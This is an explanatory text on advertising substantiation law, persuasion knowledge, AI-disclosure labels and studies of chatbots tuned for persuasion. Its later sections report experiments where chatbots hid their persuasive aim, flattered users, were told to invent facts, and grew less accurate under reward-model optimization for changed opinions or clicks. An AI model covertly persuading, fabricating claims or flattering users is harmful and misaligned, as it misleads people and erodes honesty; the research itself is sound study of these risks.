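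A company that tests its ads therefore has a reason to include a few vague boasts among the variants. If "the breakfast champions love" sells as much cereal as a claim about attentiveness, the company can use it without paying for a study. Requiring proof may lead companies to make fewer checkable claims as well as to make their claims more accurate, and both changes would look like an improvement to anyone counting false statements.

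The largest exemption is for politics. The FTC's (2016) policy on ads disguised as news covers only the commercial speech the agency has authority to regulate, as do its other advertising rules. The government may ban misleading commercial speech entirely, but courts protect much false speech outside commerce. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a plurality of the justices rejected the idea that the First Amendment never protects false statements.

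Lower courts then applied this reasoning to elections. In 2014 one federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's ban on knowingly false statements about ballot measures, and in 2016 another struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. Ohio allowed anyone to file a complaint, so a campaign could tie up its opponent in legal proceedings just before an election with a baseless complaint. The courts also worried about letting officials decide what is true in politics. Holmes had a similar concern about medicine, but the concern is much stronger when the officials work for elected politicians.

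Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a politician suing for defamation has had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads. A juice company needs a clinical trial before it can claim that its juice prevents heart disease, but a candidate needs no evidence to say that an opponent's health plan will close every rural hospital.

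### Competitors and industry bodies

Companies can sue each other for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. They understand the products and watch each other closely, so they may notice false claims that the FTC misses. But a competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser lacked evidence for it. It also has to show that the claim hurt its own business. If every company in an industry makes the same false claim, none of them has much reason to sue.

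POM Wonderful itself used this law to sue Coca-Cola over a drink labelled "Pomegranate Blueberry", which contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, even though federal food labelling rules also covered the drink. A jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

The advertising industry also has its own review body, the National Advertising Division, which asks companies for evidence to support their claims, often after a competitor complains. It can't force a company to cooperate, but it can refer the company to the FTC. Citeline's *Salonpas Ad Claims Pass FTC Test After Firm Refuses NAD Review* describes one such referral. Pfizer had challenged another company's claims for a pain relief patch, and that company declined to give the division information. The FTC reviewed the ads and took no action.

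The FTC has also had to stop industry bodies from being too strict. Some demanded more evidence for ads that compared brands than for other ads, which would protect established companies from newcomers with better products. The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* tells industry bodies to apply the same standard to both kinds of ads.

### Penalties, subscriptions and AI products

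Even a clear rule may not deter companies if breaking it is profitable. For decades the FTC went to court to recover money for cheated consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law the FTC had been using let courts order a company to stop its illegal conduct but not to pay back the money. The FTC can still seek money when a company violates a more specific rule or statute. Otherwise it generally has to win a case in its own administrative process and then prove in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

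Many false claims never lead to a case. If a company makes $26 million from a false claim and has a one in five chance of being caught, it would have to pay more than $130 million when caught for the claim to lose money on average. An order to stop only limits future profits.

The FTC has partly worked around the ruling with penalty notices. In April 2023 it sent almost 700 companies a list of practices it had already found illegal, including making health claims without adequate evidence. A company that knowingly engages in one of these practices after receiving the notice risks a civil penalty, then up to $50,120 per violation.

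The FTC has more power over subscriptions, because a 2010 law requires online sellers to get customers' informed consent before charging them repeatedly and provide a simple way to cancel. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon for using dark patterns to sign people up for Prime. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. According to the FTC, executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because the changes hurt revenue. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Congress has passed no similar law for political donations.

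The Pfizer rule also covers what companies say about their AI products. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than a coin toss. These cases concern companies' advertising, and the FTC has no general rule requiring evidence for a chatbot's answers.

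### Did advertisers become more truthful?

FTC orders can end particular claims, such as Kellogg's claim that its cereal improved children's attentiveness. The company had a study, but according to the FTC, only about one in nine children in it improved by the advertised amount, and about half didn't improve at all.

But the order covered claims about mental abilities, and in 2009 Kellogg's also began advertising that Rice Krispies helped support children's immunity. The FTC objected again and in 2010 extended the order to all health claims for the company's foods. A company looking for claims that sell can easily move from a banned claim to a similar one that nobody has challenged yet.

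It is harder to tell how much the threat of enforcement has changed advertising in general. In 1990 the economists Raymond Sauer and Keith Leffler concluded that the substantiation program had made ads more credible, but they inferred this from market behavior rather than by checking claims. Faerber and Kreling's results look less favorable, since more than half of the television drug ads they sampled, from decades after the Pfizer decision, were potentially misleading by their broad definition. But without a comparable sample from before 1972, their study can't show whether the rule helped.

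Researchers could run a better test with old magazines. They could randomly sample product ads from before and after 1972, hide the dates, and have experts check the claims against what was known at the time. Political ads from the same years would be a useful comparison, because the Pfizer rule never applied to them. If product ads became more accurate and political ads did not, the substantiation requirement would be a likely explanation, especially if accuracy improved most for the health and safety claims that the FTC pursued most.

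## How audiences learn to discount persuasion

No law requires proof for a political ad or a headline, so people have to rely on their own judgement. Someone who has clicked on a hundred disappointing headlines may ignore the next one. If people learn this quickly enough, misleading versions will stop winning tests, and the drift from accuracy will partly correct itself.

### What people know about persuasion

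*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the standard account of how audiences learn to discount persuasion. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about the tactics others use on them, and they use it to resist those tactics. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, it includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect people's thoughts and feelings, and whether the tactics are effective and fair.

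Suppose a salesperson tells a shopper that a jacket looks great on him. The model describes what may happen next:

1. Something makes the shopper think of a motive, such as a sign that staff earn commission.
2. The compliment changes its meaning. He had taken it as an opinion and now takes it as a sales tactic.
3. He decides how to respond. He might ignore the compliment, ask a friend or leave the shop.

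He might also buy the jacket, because it may really suit him. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* explains that the model assumes people want a correct opinion of the product. A correct opinion is sometimes the same as the seller's.

People often miss the first step, which is recognizing that someone is trying to persuade them. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that recognition depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. A shopper who is busy comparing sizes and answering questions has less to spare than a friend who is only watching.

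Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi pooled the research on persuasion knowledge in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021). Most studies find that it makes people resist more and think less of what marketers do, but the results vary considerably. As an example of the effect's size, one 2026 experiment, described below, raised persuasion knowledge by about half a standard deviation and reduced attitude change by a quarter of one.

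Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, combined 140 papers and found that persuasion knowledge, or people's understanding of persuasion tactics, rises with advertising spending up to a point and then falls. Perhaps people surrounded by ads stop paying enough attention to notice the tactics.

### Boredom or learning?

When people respond less to an ad after seeing it repeatedly, advertisers call it wear-out. Response to banner ads as a whole has fallen in a similar way. Almost half of the people who saw the first ones, in 1994, reportedly clicked on them, while typical click rates today are well below 1%.

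A fall like that can have two causes. The novelty may wear off, so that a flashing box no longer catches the eye, or people may learn that clicking is rarely worth it. The loss of novelty affects true and false ads alike, and a dishonest advertiser can reverse it with a new design, so only learning gives honest advertisers an advantage.

Google has separated people's learned responses to the ads beside its search results from their immediate reactions to the ads on the page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, use "ads blindness" for a learned fall in people's tendency to interact with ads, and "ads sightedness" for a learned rise. An ordinary A/B test mixes these learned changes with immediate reactions. One way to isolate them is to run the experiment in two stages. Randomly chosen groups see different ads for some weeks,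 and then everyone sees the same ones. Any gap in click rates that remains in the second stage must come from what people learned in the first.

The study *Focus on the Long-Term* found that users became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. It measured an ad's quality by its relevance and by how good its landing page was. Boredom can't easily explain this result, because it wouldn't make people more willing to click after seeing good ads. But a relevant ad with a well-designed landing page can still sell a supplement that doesn't work, so users were learning whether ads were useful more than whether they were true.

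### Clickbait that drew no extra clicks

Readers may have learned to ignore clickbait in the same way. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on seven features of clickbait, such as questions, lists, superlatives and words like "must".

In the first test, 149 people each saw eight headlines, one plain and seven that each used a different feature, and could press "read more". The plain headlines got 84 clicks, lists got 77, and headlines with words like "must" got 55. Plain headlines got significantly more clicks than four of the seven types and about as many as the other three. However, the headlines were about different subjects, so people may have cared more about a secret deal with Iran than about Taylor Swift's clothes.

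The second experiment showed each of 249 people one of eight headlines for the same story about Iran. Clicks didn't differ significantly between headlines, but with about 31 people per headline, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of around 35 percentage points or more, far larger than the differences publishers look for. The plain headline, "Secret Deal Allows Iran to Expand Nuke Program", was also fairly dramatic.

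Molina and colleagues then looked at 371 real headlines and found some evidence of the opposite. Lists, headlines with "this" or "these", and headlines with words like "why" got more engagement on social media than plain headlines in the results from three of the four clickbait-detection programs they used. But all four programs gave the same classification for only 47% of the headlines, and differences in topic or placement could explain the extra engagement.

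Molina and colleagues suggest experience with disappointing articles as one explanation for their experimental results. A study of Facebook posts reported in ZME Science's *What makes a Facebook clickbait title?* is consistent with this. Stock clickbait phrases lowered all three kinds of engagement it measured, and one of its researchers thought readers were "fed up" after too many disappointments. But neither study followed the same readers over time, so neither can show that they had learned anything. Publishers' traffic figures can't show this either, because Facebook was demoting these headlines while readers were getting used to them.

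### Tactics people don't notice

Persuasion knowledge can't help people who don't realize they are looking at an advertisement. Native advertising exploits this by imitating the articles or posts around it. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* compared three kinds of product photo posted by influencers. Brand selfies, which typically show a product in someone's hand without their face, triggered 1.02 points less persuasion knowledge than photos of the product alone. Purchase intention was 0.53 points lower for each additional point of persuasion knowledge. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that brand selfies raised purchase intention by about half a point by avoiding suspicion. But the link between persuasion knowledge and purchase intention is only a correlation, so people who already disliked the product may have been quicker to suspect an ad.

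An obvious remedy is to tell people when they are seeing advertising. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, covered 61 papers and found that disclosures help people recognize advertising and resist it, and lower their opinion of the brand. The effects depend on the disclosure's wording and timing, and some disclosures fail completely. In *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents*, about 220 teenagers watched a program with a product placement. A notice lasting three or six seconds made no significant difference to whether they recognized the advertising or understood its purpose.

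Age matters too, but older people are not always less suspicious. Very frequent donors to high-pressure political committees are mostly old, which might suggest less suspicion. But in an experiment on AI-written messages, older people were the ones who reacted more negatively to an AI label than to a human one.

### Labelling AI as AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed them to 1,601 Americans. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

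The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier studies often found people thought less of AI-written text. In one study, participants judged arguments less persuasive when those arguments were labeled as AI-written. But people can rate a message lower and still change their minds as much.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels on live chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults. They ran the experiment in the last week of July, just before a European Union rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them using facts and evidence, and to hide that aim.

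| What participants saw | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the plain label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without the label, at least 98% knew. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the Gallegos experiment only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and the label still made no difference. Knowing who wrote something may matter less than knowing what they want, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

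The longer disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, but it also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the aim from that of learning it had been concealed. A campaign writing its own disclosure would choose gentler words, and people might stop noticing a disclosure they saw every day.

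Warnings have been less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither significantly changed how sure people were that they had been right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

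The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by almost as much, 0.08 or 0.09, though only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. The data don't rule out a reduction of 0.19 or 0.20 in that belief, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance was the smallest effect that would matter. Still, the warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for, which may be how flattery keeps working on people who have recognized it.

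### When honest senders lose

A label that makes people more suspicious may not make them more accurate. Suppose people believe 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and the label lowers these figures to 50% and 30%. They are now harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But the labels also made people more skeptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. People treated the label as a judgment of the claim, though it only described how the image was made.

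Discounting can hurt honest senders even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose 40 of 100 supplements work, and all 40 sellers truthfully advertise theirs as "proven to work". Some of the other 60 sellers make the same claim falsely. A bottle costs $10 and is worth $20 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying makes sense only if the chance that it works is above 50%. By Bayes' rule, that chance is the number of true claims divided by the number of all claims:

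| Sellers making the claim falsely | Chance that an advertised supplement works | Should people buy? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40/46 = 87% | Yes |
| 20 | 40/60 = 67% | Yes |
| 48 | 40/88 = 45% | No |

In the last row, the 40 honest sellers lose all their customers without having said anything false. Buyers avoid 48 useless products but also miss 40 that work. An honest seller can win buyers back only by doing something the others can't easily copy, such as offering a money-back guarantee. A law that requires proof helps honest sellers too, because it removes some of the false claims that make buyers doubt the true ones.

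### When people learn whom to trust

Buyers in this example do badly because they can't tell the sellers apart. A track record can fix that. Suppose a sender is equally likely to be honest, with claims that are always true, or careless, with claims that are true half the time. A careless sender gets three claims right in a row one time in eight. If someone checks three claims and all are true, the odds that the sender is honest are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If nobody checks, the odds stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many claims the sender makes.

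To learn to discount a sender's claims, people need repeated dealings with a sender they can recognize, feedback about whether its claims were true, and enough time for both. Skiers seem to have had all three, since they apparently distrusted resorts' snow reports only at weekends, when resorts exaggerated. Google's users also get quick feedback each time they click on an ad, but someone taking a supplement to prevent colds gets almost none.

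Training can replace some of this experience, but the effect may fade. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports a randomized trial of a five-day game that taught players to spot misleading messages. Players got better at recognizing misinformation, partly because their persuasion knowledge had improved, but the gain didn't last.

Meanwhile, senders change their tactics. S. Shyam Sundar, one of Molina's co-authors, calls this "a cat and mouse game" in Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*. After social media platforms penalized headlines that withheld information, publishers turned to partisan emotion, according to CSMaP's *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*. A more recent analysis, described in Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point*, classed about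 18% of headlines as "rage bait" and 14% as "information bait". The rage bait got far more shares, comments and angry reactions, but the analysis compared different stories, so some of the anger may have been about the news itself.

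## Persuasion and accuracy in chatbots tuned to change minds

Nobody who studied Upworthy's headlines or campaigns' video ads checked whether the versions that won tests were less accurate than the ones that lost. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made that comparison for chatbots in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They trained chatbots to change people's political opinions and then fact-checked the chatbots' claims.

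The researchers ran three experiments with British adults and collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated their support for one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated the position again. The models were instructed to persuade participants without revealing that goal. Participants had to stay for two exchanges to get paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final support between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

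A conversation with GPT-4o raised support by about nine points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

To measure accuracy, GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers. All 198 messages came from one model, so it is less clear how well the method works on messages from the other models. The method also judges claims one at a time, so it can't catch a chatbot that misleads people by citing only the true facts that favor its side, as POM Wonderful's ads did.

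### Rewarding changed opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training for persuasion. The first used a reward model that predicted changes in belief:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation off after every exchange, so a conversation with seven exchanges gave seven training examples.
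3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to memorize the examples.
4. In new conversations, a chatbot wrote 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

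The last step is best-of-*n* selection for changed opinions instead of clicks. On the scale introduced earlier, choosing the best of 12 replies is 1.6 nats, compared with 0.64 for the best of four headlines, and a conversation involves several such choices.

The second method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far each person's opinion would be expected to move, given their starting view and background. They fine-tuned open models, which anyone can download and modify, on about 9,000 conversations that moved opinions much further than expected.

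The table shows the effects of both methods, along with two other comparisons from the same study.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
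| Telling an open model to make up facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The first row directly measures drift from accuracy. The same models wrote replies under the same kinds of instructions, with or without selection, so selection must have caused the fall in accuracy. The fall was small compared with the 71–77% of these models' claims that were accurate without any training for persuasion. Persuasion rose proportionally more, by about a third of the original 7.3 points. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

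With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. In the headline formula, too, selection adds little when the spread between variants, *s*, is small.

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations probably made the open models more accurate because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, whose claims in the first experiment were 85% accurate. The open models may just have picked up the habits of a more accurate model. It is also unsurprising that fine-tuning did not make them more persuasive. One person's change of opinion is a very noisy measurement, and many of the selected conversations must have succeeded because the participant was easily persuaded. The reward model could average out some of that luck across tens of thousands of conversations.

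The largest fall in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. The later version was more persuasive than the earlier one and much less accurate, although the two were about the same size. Nobody outside the company can tell from these results whether training on users' approval was responsible, because OpenAI's methods aren't public.

### More claims, less accurate claims

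The chatbots also had instructions to follow one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or asking about their views before arguing. The best strategy was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which raised support by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and asking about people's views first both did worse than the bare instruction.

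Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the combinations of model, training and instructions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The reward model apparently gave higher scores to replies with more claims, since using it added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations.

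Personalization mattered much less. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age and party. They also trained some models on personalized conversations. These methods added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Earlier experiments on microtargeting were too small to distinguish an effect of this size from zero.

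The instruction to provide facts made the chatbot's claims less accurate. When given this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

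| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

In a preprint from July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues put the last figure at 29.7%.

Multiplying the rows gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims participants read. An average conversation contained about 4.7 accurate claims and 0.9 inaccurate ones, while the most persuasive conversations contained about 15.8 and 6.8. The most persuasive conversations therefore had over three times as many accurate claims, but more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. About 35% of the roughly 17 extra claims were inaccurate. We would expect this if a model starts with the claims it is most likely to get right and then adds less reliable ones.

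### By-product or cause?

There are two possible explanations for why persuasion and inaccuracy rose together. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because a writer can make them as dramatic as necessary. Or claims of any kind might persuade, and the model might produce more false ones as a by-product of trying to supply more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

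An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose every claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion whether or not it is true. One reply makes five true claims and another makes nine true claims and three false ones:

score of the first reply = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

score of the second reply = 12 × 0.3 = 3.6

The reward model scores the second reply higher, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though being false added nothing to a claim's score. If a fact-checking program deletes the three false claims, the reply still scores 2.7, more than the first reply. A developer could therefore make a persuasive chatbot accurate with only a modest loss of persuasiveness.

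Now suppose a false claim adds 0.6 points. The second reply scores 4.5, but a reply with 12 false claims would score 7.2. Stronger optimization would replace true claims with false ones until every claim was false, and a chatbot that had to be accurate would always score lower than one that didn't.

The formula for the shift in accuracy gives a loss in both cases, because the correlation *r* is negative whenever the replies with the most claims are also the least accurate, whatever the reason. But an estimate of *r* can't predict what will happen when the model changes. If inaccuracy is a by-product, a model that knows more true facts might show no shift.

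Hackenburg and colleagues tested the two explanations in two ways. In one, they told a large open model to use made-up facts, which did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.51 percentage points, which on average adds less than one falsehood to a conversation with fewer than 40 claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how persuasive a chatbot that lied freely could be.

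They also checked whether conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, and did not find this in any of the four sets of conversations. In the third experiment, each accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, compared with about 0.01 points for each inaccurate claim. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The penalty for inaccuracy was far larger in one part of the first experiment, but that part included several very small models that were probably bad at both facts and persuasion.

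Those comparisons are correlational, because no one randomly varied the number of false claims while keeping everything else the same. They make it unlikely that false claims had a large advantage, and they fit the by-product explanation better than the fabrication test does.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of volume more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

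The researchers then made the models write at the debaters' pace, with replies of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI. Because the restriction also made replies shorter and slower, it doesn't isolate the effect of making fewer claims. But participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as their ratings of feeling understood.

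Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

So these results suggest that falsehood carries little or no penalty, even if it earns no reward. Training a model on people's reactions doesn't reward it for checking its claims, and if inventing a statistic is easier than finding one, training could favor invention. This pressure is weaker than a direct reward for lying, but it could produce many falsehoods in a model that has learned few relevant facts.

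### Elections and conspiracy theories

How many relevant facts a model can supply depends partly on which side it has to argue. Before presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). The effects on voters' preferences were larger than researchers usually find for video ads. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to an online summary of the paper.

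Nature Asia (2025) reports that here too, facts and evidence persuaded people more than talk about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for their opponents. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". They suggest that the models may have had more information about one side than the other. If so, two campaigns could give the same chatbot the same instructions to be truthful and still mislead voters to different degrees.

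A chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate when the facts support its position. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

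That result is good evidence that persuasion doesn't require falsehood, but weaker evidence that training for persuasion is safe, because the researchers hadn't optimized the model to change minds and had given it positions that were easy to defend truthfully. Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A model arguing that the moon landings were fake will soon have to make false claims.

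Most of the political positions in the *Science* study fall between these extremes. People can defend most policies with real evidence, but perhaps cannot produce 25 separate pieces of it in nine minutes.

### Have newer models escaped the trade-off?

If inaccuracy is mainly a by-product, it should shrink as models learn more and make fewer mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment in July 2026 gives some support for this. They took their policy issues and their instruction to persuade with facts from the *Science* study, but their chatbot ran on GPT-5.6. The same automatic fact-checking method rated 95.7% of the claims in the experiment as accurate.

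More than half of the claims that failed scored exactly 50, so the checker may have been unable to judge them. Accuracy varied by topic, from 83.5% to 99.3%.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that GPT-5.6 made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the average in the earlier study. But the earlier average includes small models and chatbots that were telling stories or asking questions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, given the same instruction to use facts, made more than 25 claims in a conversation of perhaps seven messages, while GPT-5.6 made about 8.5 in a conversation of about four. GPT-5.6 therefore made fewer claims per message than the models whose accuracy had fallen furthest, which may account for some of the improvement.

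GPT-5.6 also seems to have achieved its 12.6-point effect with far fewer claims than the older models needed, which suggests that persuasion doesn't depend only on the number of claims. The comparison is rough because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose persuadable topics and measured how much each person's support changed, without a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Using a better model doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, although all were commercial models released between 2024 and 2026.

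Neither of these 2026 studies repeated the experiment most relevant to AI training, which is to add a reward model and measure the effect on accuracy. GPT-5.6 was accurate when a prompt told it to persuade people with facts, but a reward model that selected the most persuasive of 20 replies might still have favored the least accurate ones. Applying the *Science* study's reward model to a current chatbot would test this, preferably with positions that are hard to defend truthfully.

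### People who can walk away

Participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part in a study. The conversations with AI and human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing immigration policy with a chatbot that texted them unprompted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation and note that people could ignore the chatbot in a real campaign.

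The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the debating experiments. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 2% of them stay for a full conversation with its chatbot. If those 20,000 respond as the paid participants did, average support among everyone texted would be about 0.26 points higher at first and 0.04 points higher several months later. Both figures exceed the 0.015 points that researchers estimated for a typical political video ad in the field. But the 2% is a guess, and people who choose to argue with a political chatbot may be unusually hard or easy to persuade.

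Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They can't survey every voter before and after, so they would probably optimize for something easier to count, such as replies. This could affect accuracy differently than optimizing for changed minds. If long messages full of statistics make people leave the conversation, training on replies would favor fewer claims, and the errors that came with the extra claims might disappear. But it might also favor worse messages, since a short, false and infuriating one could get plenty of replies.

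## Language models trained on clicks, sales and approval

Advertising platforms already count clicks, so companies can train a language model on people's behavior without surveying anyone. Meta has used those counts to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites the text of Facebook ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who were all at Meta when they did the work, describe it in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They used RLHF with clicks in place of raters' choices.

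### AdLlama

An advertiser types in some text, the tool suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, had learned by imitating a curated set of ads. AdLlama began as an improved version of that model, which the researchers then trained further:

1. They collected past ads for which advertisers had written several texts while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
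2. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, which gave about 7 million pairs.
3. They fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. They trained the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time. That is close to chance, but the labels are noisy. At a click rate of 3%, a rate measured over 2,000 views has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. If the true click rates of an ad's texts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the headline example, the text with the higher measured rate is really the better one only 71% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match the labels only that often.

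Divergent delivery may also have distorted the labels. The tool that ran these older ads searched for the most engaging text while the ads were running, so it may have shown two texts to different kinds of people.

The last step maximizes the average value of this expression:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the ad text that the model writes. The first term, *r*, is the reward model's score. The second is the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β. The third is a penalty on length, with strength α, which the researchers added because training otherwise made the ads too long. The earlier formula for the result of RLHF therefore gains a length term:

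new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^((r − α · length)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write "a warm jacket" and "our warmest jacket", and the second scores 0.5 higher after the length penalty. Training then makes the second text 2.7 times as likely as the first if β is 0.5, and about 150 times as likely if β is 0.1, whether or not the jacket is the shop's warmest.

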